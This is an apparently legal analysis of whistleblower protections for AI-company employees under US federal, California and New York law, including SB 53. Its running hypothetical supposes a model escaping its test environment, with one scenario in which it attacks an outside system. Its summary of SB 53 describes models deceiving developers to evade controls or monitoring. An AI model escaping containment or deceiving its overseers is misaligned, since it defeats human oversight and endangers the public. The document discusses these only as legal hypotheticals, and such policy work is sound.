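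The most important rule for exit agreements is section 12964.5 of the Government Code. Since 2022 it has barred employers from using a separation agreement to stop a departing employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and anything else she reasonably believes to be unlawful. A non-disparagement clause that restricts what she can say about workplace conditions is unenforceable unless it contains a sentence preserving this right. Unlike section 1102.5, this rule also protects disclosures to the press.

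The company must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer, and must give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met that minimum, but a lawyer discouraging her from getting advice would defeat the minimum's purpose.

It is unclear how far these protections extend to AI safety. If an engineer believes her company broke SB 53 by skipping a test required by its own framework, she can argue that this was an unlawful act in the workplace. The company might reply that the law covers only how it treats its staff. Her reading seems better, because the statute covers "any other conduct" that she reasonably believes is unlawful. But if the test was optional, she has no unlawful act to disclose.

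California also lets companies keep the amount of a severance payment secret and obtain a general release of claims. Stricter limits apply when an employee settles a claim she has already filed, but they mainly cover harassment and discrimination. An employee who settles a retaliation lawsuit over AI safety may therefore agree to a silence clause that the company could not have put in her ordinary exit papers.

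### The labor board's McLaren Macomb rule

Federal labour law offers another protection, though it may not last. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had offered severance agreements to workers it was laying off. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) recounts that the agreements banned statements that "could disparage or harm the image of the Employer" and required workers to keep the terms secret. The board held that offering such broad terms was unlawful, whether or not anyone signed, because employees have a right to act together over pay and working conditions.

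The rule covers workplaces without a union, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026). It does not cover supervisors, as IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) noted when OpenAI's terms became public. OpenAI's lifelong ban would very likely have broken the rule for ordinary researchers, but not for team heads.

Even for ordinary researchers, the underlying right covers working conditions, not danger to the public. In an April 2026 decision described in the NLRB's weekly summary (NLRB, 2026), a Los Angeles nonprofit had dismissed an employee who emailed an outside partner to object that a planned mural was racially and culturally offensive. The board found no violation, because the email was not for employees' "mutual aid and protection". An AI company could make the same argument about a researcher who warns that its model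 endangers the public. She would have a better case if she and her colleagues complained together that managers were pressing them to sign off on unsafe tests.

The rule was still binding in November 2026, but the board may soon overturn it. In a single week in April, the board unanimously applied it to Prime Communications and two Republican members said they were open to reconsidering it. The Senate confirmed a third Republican in August, giving Republicans the three votes the board traditionally requires to overrule a precedent. That month the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed the rule among those she was challenging, according to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026).

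Carey, the NLRB General Counsel, wants the board to forbid only agreements that explicitly waive employees' labour rights in overly broad terms, as Mondaq's *New NLRB General Counsel Signals Sweeping Changes To Biden-Era Labor Precedent* explains. Some clauses would still be unlawful. In a brief asking the board to overrule McLaren Macomb, she argued that the non-disparagement clause in the new case was unlawful but defended the confidentiality clause.

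The general counsel's views matter even before the board rules, because employees cannot sue under this law themselves. An employee has to file a charge, usually within six months, and the general counsel can decline to prosecute it without court review. So if a company offers an employee a broad silence clause today, the company could be breaking the law and she could still get no remedy.

### A sample clause, marked up

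Suppose an engineer who supervises nobody leaves an AI developer in San Francisco in November 2026. The company offers her six months' pay that it does not otherwise owe her if she signs the fictional agreement below. The left-hand column contains its full text.

| Words of the agreement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The Employee releases all claims arising from her employment so far," | Valid, with a few exceptions | She receives new money in return. She would usually lose any claim for retaliation that has already happened. |
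| "and gives up any SEC award for reporting the Company." | Void | Monolith used a similar waiver, which broke Rule 21F-17. |
| "She will keep the Company's model weights and source code secret." | Valid | These are ordinary trade secrets. She can still disclose them as 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) allows. |
| "Without the Company's consent, she will not report suspected violations of law to a government agency," | Void | Section 1102.5 protects these reports, and Rule 21F-17 also protects those to the SEC about securities. |
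| "or give an agency any other information about its models." | Uncertain | SB 53 may protect a warning of catastrophic risk. For smaller lawful dangers, she would have to persuade a court that enforcing the term is against public policy. |
| "She will never disparage the Company or its products," | Void as written | It lacks the sentence that section 12964.5 requires. |
| "or reveal that this agreement exists." | Void for now | McLaren Macomb forbids such a broad term for non-supervisors, but the board may overrule it. |
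| "Any breach forfeits her vested equity." | Uncertain | The company cannot use it to enforce void terms. For other breaches, a court might call it a penalty, since she would lose the same amount for a trivial breach as for a serious one. |

The company could fix the non-disparagement term by adding the sentence California requires, which would let the engineer disclose conduct she reasonably believes is unlawful. If she then told a newspaper that the company was about to release a dangerous model, and the release broke no law, she would probably breach the term.

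## Whistleblower statutes in securities and other sectors

Congress has barred listed companies, nuclear plants, airlines and federal contractors from retaliating against whistleblowers. When an employee's report qualifies for protection, these statutes pass all four tests: they forbid the employer to retaliate, let the employee bring a claim, prevent any contract from waiving her rights, and let a federal agency or court order a remedy. They differ in whom they protect, what the report must be about, and who must receive it.

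An engineer at a hypothetical AI developer finds that a new model can escape its test environment, a closed set of computers, and reach the open internet. She tells her manager, and the company fires her for reporting it. None of these federal laws protects her on these facts alone, but each could if the facts were slightly different.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the listed frauds

In 2001 an executive at Enron, an energy company, warned its chairman about false accounts. Enron's outside lawyers then advised the company that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron collapsed within months, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

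Section 806 of the act, which the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* contains as section 1514A, applies to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file reports with it. It also covers subsidiaries included in their consolidated accounts. An employee is protected if she reasonably believes she is reporting one of the following:

- mail, wire, bank or securities fraud;
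- a violation of any SEC rule or regulation;
- a violation of any federal law on fraud against shareholders.

She may report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate misconduct. The list does not include journalists or independent evaluators such as METR. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the statute did not protect two Boeing auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper about the company's financial controls.

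The statute also doesn't cover reports of danger to the public, so the engineer has to connect the escape to a fraud or an SEC rule. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), a fire safety engineer at a listed engineering company complained that a colleague was approving fire safety designs without reviewing them properly. A federal appeals court accepted that he needed only a reasonable belief in a violation, but thought nobody could reasonably believe that the colleague's conduct amounted to defrauding shareholders.

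The AI engineer would have a better case if her company had told investors that its test environments were secure. A frontier developer's value depends heavily on a few models, so a serious containment failure could matter much more to its shareholders than one colleague's careless reviews mattered to AECOM's. It would also help if her report mentioned what the company told investors, because if she gave only a technical warning, she would have to argue later that she had fraud in mind.

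The engineer might also report a fraud on customers. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), two employees of a company that ran clinical trials said it had fired them for reporting falsified trial data. The Labor Department's review board revived their complaint and reasoned that the statute protects employees who report mail or wire fraud, even if shareholders are not the victims. Some courts have read the statute more narrowly. Under the board's reading, the engineer would be protected if she reasonably believed that the company was winning customers by emailing them containment results it knew to be false.

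### Contractors of listed companies

Section 806 also forbids retaliation by a contractor, subcontractor or agent of a public company. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), two former employees of private companies in the Fidelity group said their employers had retaliated against them for reporting problems with Fidelity's mutual funds. Jackie Lawson had questioned how the funds' expenses were calculated, and Jonathan Zang had objected to errors in a draft filing with the SEC. The funds were public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees. If section 806 protected only a public company's own employees, almost nobody who knew about a fraud at the funds could have used it.

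The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the section also protects a private contractor's employees. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that a babysitter could then bring a federal case against a parent who happened to work for Walmart. The majority did not decide where the protection ends, because Lawson and Zang had reported fraud on the public funds' own shareholders. Later that year, a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed a claim by a man who had reported that his private employer was overbilling Merck, a listed drug company. The court did not think *Lawson* covered reports of fraud in which the listed company was the alleged victim.

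*Lawson* could help employees of a private AI developer that supplies a listed company. Microsoft, for example, sells products built on OpenAI's models. An OpenAI engineer who reported that Microsoft was misleading its shareholders about the containment of those models would have a strong argument under *Lawson*. Her argument would be weak if she reported only that OpenAI had misled Microsoft, because that resembles the Merck case.

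### Dodd-Frank and reports to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also protects people at private companies, but only if they report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said it fired him soon after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank, because Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

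The Court thought this fitted the law's purpose of getting people to tell the SEC what they know. Congress had also created awards for that purpose. People who voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The engineer would get no award for exposing an unsafe model unless the SEC also penalised the company for breaking securities law.

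An employee's protection depends on the order in which she makes her reports. Since 2020, SEC rules have required her to report to the agency in writing before the retaliation happens. If she has done so and then also tells her manager, Dodd-Frank protects her even if the company fires her for what she told the manager. If she tells only her manager and her employer is private, she usually has no claim under either Dodd-Frank or Sarbanes-Oxley. This is unfortunate because most companies want to hear about a problem first, and an employee who gives her company the chance to fix it risks going unprotected.

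Separately, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) makes it a crime for any employer to interfere with a person's job in retaliation for their giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. According to Wilson and colleagues, the OpenAI whistleblowers cited this statute in their 2024 complaint. Only prosecutors can bring charges under it, and they rarely do.

### Which AI developers are listed

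Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have been public companies for years, so section 806 already covers their American AI researchers. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, listed that June. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI was still private.

SpaceX's listing makes xAI part of a listed group, so xAI may not fire an engineer for telling her manager about a fraud on shareholders. This protection matters to staff because xAI's own whistleblowing policy promises them little.

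Federal appeals courts have refused to apply section 806 to people who work outside the United States, including an American lawyer at Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong. Google DeepMind's researchers in London would probably have to rely on British law, and Alibaba's New York listing gives its engineers in China little protection.

### What a listing changes for employees

The most important change for Anthropic's employees is that section 806 now protects internal reports. An employee who suspects the company of deceiving investors can get federal protection by telling her supervisor, whereas before Anthropic registered its shares she had to write to the SEC. She would have a good argument for protection even if she made the report in October, before the section covered Anthropic, and Anthropic fired her in December, because the section restricts what a covered company may do and Anthropic was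 covered when it fired her.

A public company also makes more statements that could turn out to be false. It must publish annual and quarterly reports describing the main risks to its business, and it can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on that theory. Alphabet had warned in general terms about privacy failures and reported no material change to its risks, although Google had already discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. If an AI company wrote that its models "could" escape their test environments when one already had, the engineer could reasonably suspect the same violation.

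SEC rules require public companies to have procedures for getting important information to the people who prepare their SEC filings. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle charges that included failing to collect and assess employees' complaints about workplace misconduct for this purpose. An AI engineer who found that the results of failed safety tests never reached the executives responsible for her company's filings could report that as a possible violation, even if nobody had lied.

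Some public promises are too vague to help a whistleblower much. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. An engineer who thought Anthropic was rushing a release might believe he had misled investors. A court could find, as in *Singh v. Cigna*, that no reasonable investor would treat such a general promise as a guarantee. Her belief would be much easier to defend if she had seen a message showing that, when he spoke, executives had already decided to ignore the test results.

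Nasdaq also requires each listed company to publish a code of conduct that covers all staff and protects people who report questionable behaviour. Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covered only its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the listing obliges it to promise broader protection publicly, and it can't drop that promise while it stays listed. But Nasdaq enforces its rules against companies, and an employee generally can't sue under them.

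A stock market listing should also weaken a company's leverage over people who have left. OpenAI's threat to exclude former employees from its share sales would have had little force if they could have sold on an exchange. At Anthropic, however, most existing holders could not sell freely for up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

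Securities whistleblower laws do not protect a report about a danger that the company has honestly disclosed. If Anthropic told investors that one of its models had escaped and might do so again, an engineer who repeated this to her manager would not be reporting fraud. The same would be true of OpenAI if it listed its shares. Securities law usefully gives companies a reason to be truthful about their risks, but a company that is truthful can fire the engineer without violating that law.

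### Nuclear power

Nuclear law comes closer to protecting safety warnings as such. Under 42 U.S.C. 5851, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensees, licence applicants, and their contractors and subcontractors may not punish an employee for reporting a violation of the federal nuclear safety laws. The employee may tell her employer or the NRC, or testify before Congress. She may also refuse to take part in an unlawful practice if she has told her employer why it is unlawful.

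In 1984 two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the nuclear whistleblower statute protected quality inspectors who reported faults only to their own companies. One held that it did, because inspectors are essential to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's system of control, while the other held that an employee had to contact a public authority. Congress amended the statute in 1992 to protect internal reports. AI safety researchers are in much the same position as the inspectors, since their job is to find faults and tell colleagues about them.

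The statute refers to violations, but NRC rules cover so much of what can go wrong that a nuclear worker can usually point to one. In 1995 another appeals court protected a carpenter at a Florida plant who had argued with his foreman about how to check tools for radioactive contamination. The court added that not every passing remark about safety would be protected.

The NRC can also enforce the ban on retaliation itself. Under 10 CFR 50.7, it can fine a company that retaliates, or suspend or revoke its licence. In 1996, after workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had faced retaliation for raising safety concerns, the NRC ordered the plant's operator to hire an independent firm to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. All three of the plant's reactors were shut at the time, and the operator needed the NRC's permission to restart them. A delay in restarting would have cost the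 operator far more than one worker's back pay, so it had a strong reason to change.

The law could protect the AI engineer if her employer were a contractor to a nuclear plant. For example, the plant's operator might hire the developer to run its model on the plant's network, and she might warn that the model could get out of its restricted area and into the control systems. NRC rules require operators to protect the computers that perform safety functions from cyberattack. If she reasonably thought the set-up broke those rules, she would be protected even if she told only her manager. The law would not protect her for a warning about the same model running in the developer's own laboratory.

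### Aviation

The aviation statute, 49 U.S.C. 42121, dates from 2000. It protects people who tell their employer or the federal government about a suspected violation of Federal Aviation Administration rules or other federal law on air safety. Wilson and colleagues point out that employees can also refuse work that they reasonably believe would break aviation rules.

The statute originally covered airlines and their contractors. Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. For the 20 years before that, airline mechanics had clearer protection under the law than Boeing's engineers, even though the engineers also designed aircraft under FAA rules. The engineer in the example could be covered if her company's model was used to plan safety inspections for an airline, and she warned that the model could leave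 its test environment and alter real maintenance records in breach of FAA rules.

Aviation also has a way to collect warnings that don't allege a violation. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report near misses and other hazards. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The system does not forbid employers to retaliate, though anonymity makes retaliation harder. AI companies could use a similar system to collect reports of models that nearly escaped.

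Aviation whistleblowers have a good rule about who is protected, but they still complain that the Labor Department is slow to act on retaliation.

### Federal contractors

If the engineer has no fraud or broken rule to report, the laws most likely to protect them are those for federal contractors. 41 U.S.C. 4712 applies to contractors of most civilian agencies, and 10 U.S.C. 4701 applies to those of the Defense Department and NASA. According to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), both laws cover reports of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or violations of law connected to a federal contract or grant, as well as reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

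The engineer may report to Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the Government Accountability Office, the officials who manage the contract, or law enforcement. Inside the company, she must tell someone responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct. Her line manager may not qualify, so reporting to the compliance team would be safer.

Judges have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" in the similar law for federal employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court said such a case depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen, and how serious it would be. Chambers later won her job back. By those standards, the engineer would have a good case if the model had escaped in 3 of 50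 trials and attacked an outside system in one of them, but a poor one if she argued only that some later model might escape.

### How close the link to the contract must be

Many AI companies work for the government. In mid-2025, for instance, the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Much of what these companies do has nothing to do with that work, however, and the contractor laws don't clearly state whether a report must concern it. Consider three versions of the example:

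1. The company is about to deliver the model to the Navy under a defence contract.
2. The company sells the model to the public and to the Navy, but it escaped during tests for a commercial release.
3. The company sells the Department of Agriculture a few chatbot subscriptions, and the model that escaped is a research system that no customer uses.

The engineer is very likely protected in the first version, since the danger comes from the contracted product. The engineer also has a strong claim in the second, because the Navy would receive a model with the same flaw. The third version is the hardest case.

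The wording favours the engineer even there. Congress required a link to a contract or grant for mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law, but not for dangers to public health or safety. Courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate. The company would reply that the laws exist to protect federal programmes, and that on her reading a single chatbot subscription would give every employee of a large company a federal right to report any danger. That argument resembles Justice Sotomayor's objection about the babysitter. The engineer has the better reading of the text, but relying on it would be risky because some judges would find the company's argument persuasive.

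Even the first version may be less secure than it looks because of the agreement's form. OpenAI's 2025 defence award was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement the Defense Department uses for prototypes, which is generally neither a procurement contract nor a grant. OpenAI could argue that someone who worked only on that project was not a contractor's employee. The outcome may depend on whether the company also held ordinary federal contracts.

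Work for intelligence agencies falls outside both laws. The False Claims Act fills part of the gap by forbidding retaliation against people who try to stop fraud on the government. It could protect the engineer if her company were billing an agency for containment tests it had never run.

### Pressure from the government

The contractor laws forbid retaliation even at the request of a federal official, who might want a contractor to get rid of a troublesome employee, especially one who talks to Congress. National Law Review notes one narrow exception, for a mandatory order that the official has legal authority to give.

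That exception became more important on 20 November 2026, when President Trump ordered contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the White House or an agency considers privileged. The order does not mention employees and cannot override the statutes. But a company told to withhold information might claim that it had to discipline an engineer for speaking to a committee, and no court has yet ruled on whether the exception would apply.

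The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (S. 874), which the Senate passed by unanimous consent on 29 April 2026, would restrict officials more tightly. According to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, it would forbid officials from requesting a reprisal and let agencies propose discipline for those who do. It would also extend protection to contractors in intelligence work. The Senate passed a second bill with almost the same name, S. 4631, on 21 May (Congressional Record, 2026).

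The National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) reported that the House unanimously passed its own version, H.R. 5578, in July. That version left out intelligence contractors, and FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* noted that the two chambers still had to settle their differences. The House took up S. 4631 on 30 November. The bill won a voice vote, but the member who had moved it objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the decision, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) listed a recorded vote for the next day. Because the House was voting on an amended text, the Senate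 would have to agree to the changes before the bill could go to the president.

The bill would help AI researchers on government projects. It would do nothing for a colleague whose employer has no federal contract or grant.

### The sectors compared

The last column gives the facts that would bring the engineer's report about the escaping model under each law.

| Law | Who is protected | Subject of the report | Who may receive it | Facts the engineer needs |
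|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Staff of companies registered with the SEC, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Listed frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Supervisors, company investigators, federal agencies, Congress | Her listed employer misled investors about containment |
| Dodd-Frank | Staff of public and private companies | Breaches of securities law | The SEC | Her employer misled investors, and she wrote to the SEC before it fired her |
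| Nuclear, 42 U.S.C. 5851 | Staff of licensees, applicants and their contractors | Breaches of nuclear safety law | The employer, the NRC, Congress | The model runs at a nuclear plant, and its escape would break an NRC rule |
| Aviation, 49 U.S.C. 42121 | Staff of airlines, aircraft makers and their contractors | Breaches of air safety law | The employer, the federal government | The model does safety work for an airline, and its escape would break an FAA rule |
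| Contractors, 41 U.S.C. 4712 and 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Staff of federal contractors and grantees | Misconduct linked to a contract or grant; substantial and specific dangers | Company investigators, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, Congress | Her employer has a federal contract, and the danger is concrete |

### What the AI sector lacks

Congress would achieve very little by copying the nuclear statute and applying it to AI. The carpenter in Florida was protected because the NRC had rules about contamination. Legal 500 calls AI underregulated, and no federal agency licenses frontier models or has written a rule on how securely a company must contain one during tests.

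A danger standard like the one for contractors avoids this problem because it doesn't need a rulebook. But the engineer then has to predict how likely and how serious a judge will consider a harm that may never have happened before. A specific rule, such as one barring models from reaching the internet during dangerous-capability tests, would let her check for herself whether the company had broken it. Technical rules take years to write and could be out of date by the time they take effect, so it makes sense to adopt the danger standard first and add rules later.

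A whistleblower also needs to reach someone competent to assess what she reports. A nuclear worker can call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has inspectors who know the plant and can order it to shut down. An AI engineer might have a legal right to take her test logs to the Department of Agriculture's inspector general, who investigates fraud in food programmes and may not understand them.

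## State law in California, New York and Illinois

The engineer who told her manager that a model could escape its test environment has no federal claim on those facts alone. New York law probably protects her if she works there. In California, her protection depends on whether her job includes managing such risks, how many people an escape could hurt, and whether her company broke a law.

### California's general whistleblower law

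Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report legal violations to the government or inside the company. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that there is a violation. Inside the company, she may report it to anyone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She may also refuse to take part in something illegal.

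The section applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a company can't argue that a safety researcher was only doing her work. It also protects employees who report something their employer already knows. In 2014, a California nightclub fired a bartender who had complained to the owner that he hadn't paid her for three shifts. A lower court held that she had disclosed nothing because he already knew he hadn't paid her. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that her complaint was still protected. An AI company therefore can't defeat a claim by showing that its executives had already read the test results an employee reported.

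Section 1102.5 also makes an exception for an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secret information. If an engineer gave the Attorney General a folder of test logs, her company could claim that it fired her for revealing its secrets. The federal immunity for trade secret disclosures would protect her from a trade secret lawsuit, but it doesn't bar the company from firing her. She would be safer describing the violation first and letting investigators request the logs.

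### Dismissal against public policy

California employees can also sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), Gordon Tameny said the oil company had fired him because he refused to help fix petrol prices. The California Supreme Court let him sue in tort, meaning for a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract, so an at-will clause is no defence.

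In *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992), the court limited these claims to policies found in a constitution or statute. Vincent Gantt's claim met that requirement. He said his employer had forced him out for refusing to mislead state officials investigating a colleague's complaint of sexual harassment. Six years later, in *Green v. Ralee Engineering*, the court also accepted policies found in some regulations. Richard Green, a quality inspector, said an aircraft parts maker had fired him for complaining to managers that it was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The court found the public policy in federal air safety rules and allowed his claim even though he had complained only inside the company.

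In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) says this tort already gives AI employees significant rights. That seems too optimistic when an employee's warning doesn't involve a broken rule. Green's job was much like an AI safety tester's, but he could cite federal rules about aircraft parts. Until California passed SB 53, an AI tester usually had no comparable rules to cite.

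### New York's Labor Law 740

New York's highest court refused to create this tort in *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983). It rejected a claim by an assistant treasurer who said the company had fired him for reporting $50 million in false accounting, and left the question to the legislature. Lawmakers passed section 740 of the Labor Law the next year, but the original version required an employee to prove an actual violation of law, so a reasonable mistake would defeat her claim.

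A much stronger version of Section 740 took effect in January 2022. It protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law or, as under the federal contractor laws, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of people. The section also covers former employees and individual contractors who have no employees of their own. A company that cancelled a former researcher's shares because she had reported a dangerous model would risk a lawsuit.

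The employee may tell a supervisor or a public body, which includes Congress, the courts, regulators and law enforcement. But before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes her supervisor already knows and won't act. California's section 1102.5 doesn't require employees to go to the company first.

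### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, most of their protections apply only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of incident:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, causing death, injury or loss of property;
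2. a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees this definition covers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading could include anyone responsible for information security, because stolen model weights could lead to a loss of property. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks. The broad reading seems better, since the legislature wrote "addressing" as well as "assessing" and directed courts to interpret the act liberally. But an employee has to decide whether to speak before a court has settled which reading is right.

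An employee also has to know whether her employer is a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Affiliates' revenue counts toward SB 53's threshold for a large developer, so xAI almost certainly became one when SpaceX bought it the following month.

### What covered employees may report

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk. She may also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. In both cases she needs only reasonable cause for her belief.

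The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. The model must be capable of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
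- by evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large. Because the report must also concern public health or safety, a company could argue that a purely financial disaster, such as an autonomous theft of $2 billion, doesn't count either.

A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) treats this rule as a limit on what a whistleblower could sue to recover. The better reading is that the rule prevents someone from reaching the $1 billion threshold by predicting a fall in the share price. The rule does not permit a company to take an employee's shares as punishment.

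Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger before it hurts anyone. Winshell, writing for the San Francisco Public Press, describes the law as protecting most reports only after harm has occurred, since three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve harm. But that list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

The permitted recipients are the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list. Luskin asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, which matters little because the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. She and LawAI are also unsure whether members of Congress qualify, which is a more serious question.

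A report to the company's compliance department may also be unprotected, because a compliance officer qualifies as a recipient only if she has authority over the employee or is a covered employee herself. Compliance staff who review safety concerns are probably covered, but it is safer for an employee to tell her manager as well.

The developer may not use a policy or contract to prevent any of these reports. Unlike section 1102.5, the new sections have no exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee who gives the Attorney General technical evidence of a catastrophic risk is in a stronger position than under the older law.

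### Notices and the anonymous channel

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights. It can either display a notice at work and send equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or send everyone a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it.

A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

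OpenAI already promised something similar in its own policy, which it can rewrite, but it cannot abolish the channel that SB 53 requires. SB 53 probably changes more at xAI, whose unpublished policy did not appear to cover safety concerns.

SB 53's anonymous reporting channel has two weaknesses. First, the law does not forbid a company from finding out who made a report, and LawAI thinks this will often be easy when only a small group may use the channel. Second, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If she sincerely reports a danger on thin evidence, and her manager identifies her and punishes her for it, she may have no claim under SB 53 even though she followed the procedure correctly.

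LawAI also criticises the lack of confidentiality when employees report to the state, but existing law offers some protection. SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

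### How the bill narrowed

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have protected contractors and advisers as well as employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to study the subject. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) recounts their warning that a company might break no law by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. SB 53 began with broad protections, but most of them had narrowed by the time it passed.

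| | March 2025 | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers protected | All employees | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Outside risk assessors | Not covered | Contracts could not stop them warning the authorities | Not covered |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm happens | No limit to one incident | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
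| Cyberattacks | Any | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only those with no meaningful human oversight |

Critics tend to overlook that the lower casualty threshold was an improvement. It doesn't make up for the other changes, because a product engineer has no more right to report a danger when they foresee a thousand deaths than when they foresee sixty.

According to Winshell, most of the narrowing happened between 2 and 5 September 2025. Wiener later told him that he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. A spokesperson said that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance", but this does not establish who asked for the narrower definition.

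### Whether the limits are justified

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits as a compromise. He told Winshell that protecting too many people might lead to more abuse of the law, and that AI companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets and being "dragged in public". The worry about abuse is reasonable, but the other two are weak reasons for excluding product engineers. SB 53 protects only reports made inside the company or to the authorities, so covering more employees would not have protected anyone who went to the press.

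LawAI gives a better reason, that people who work on these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. But the legislature could have relied on the reasonable-cause standard alone to screen out poorly informed reports. An engineer who reads an alarming test result from the safety team may have good cause to believe it.

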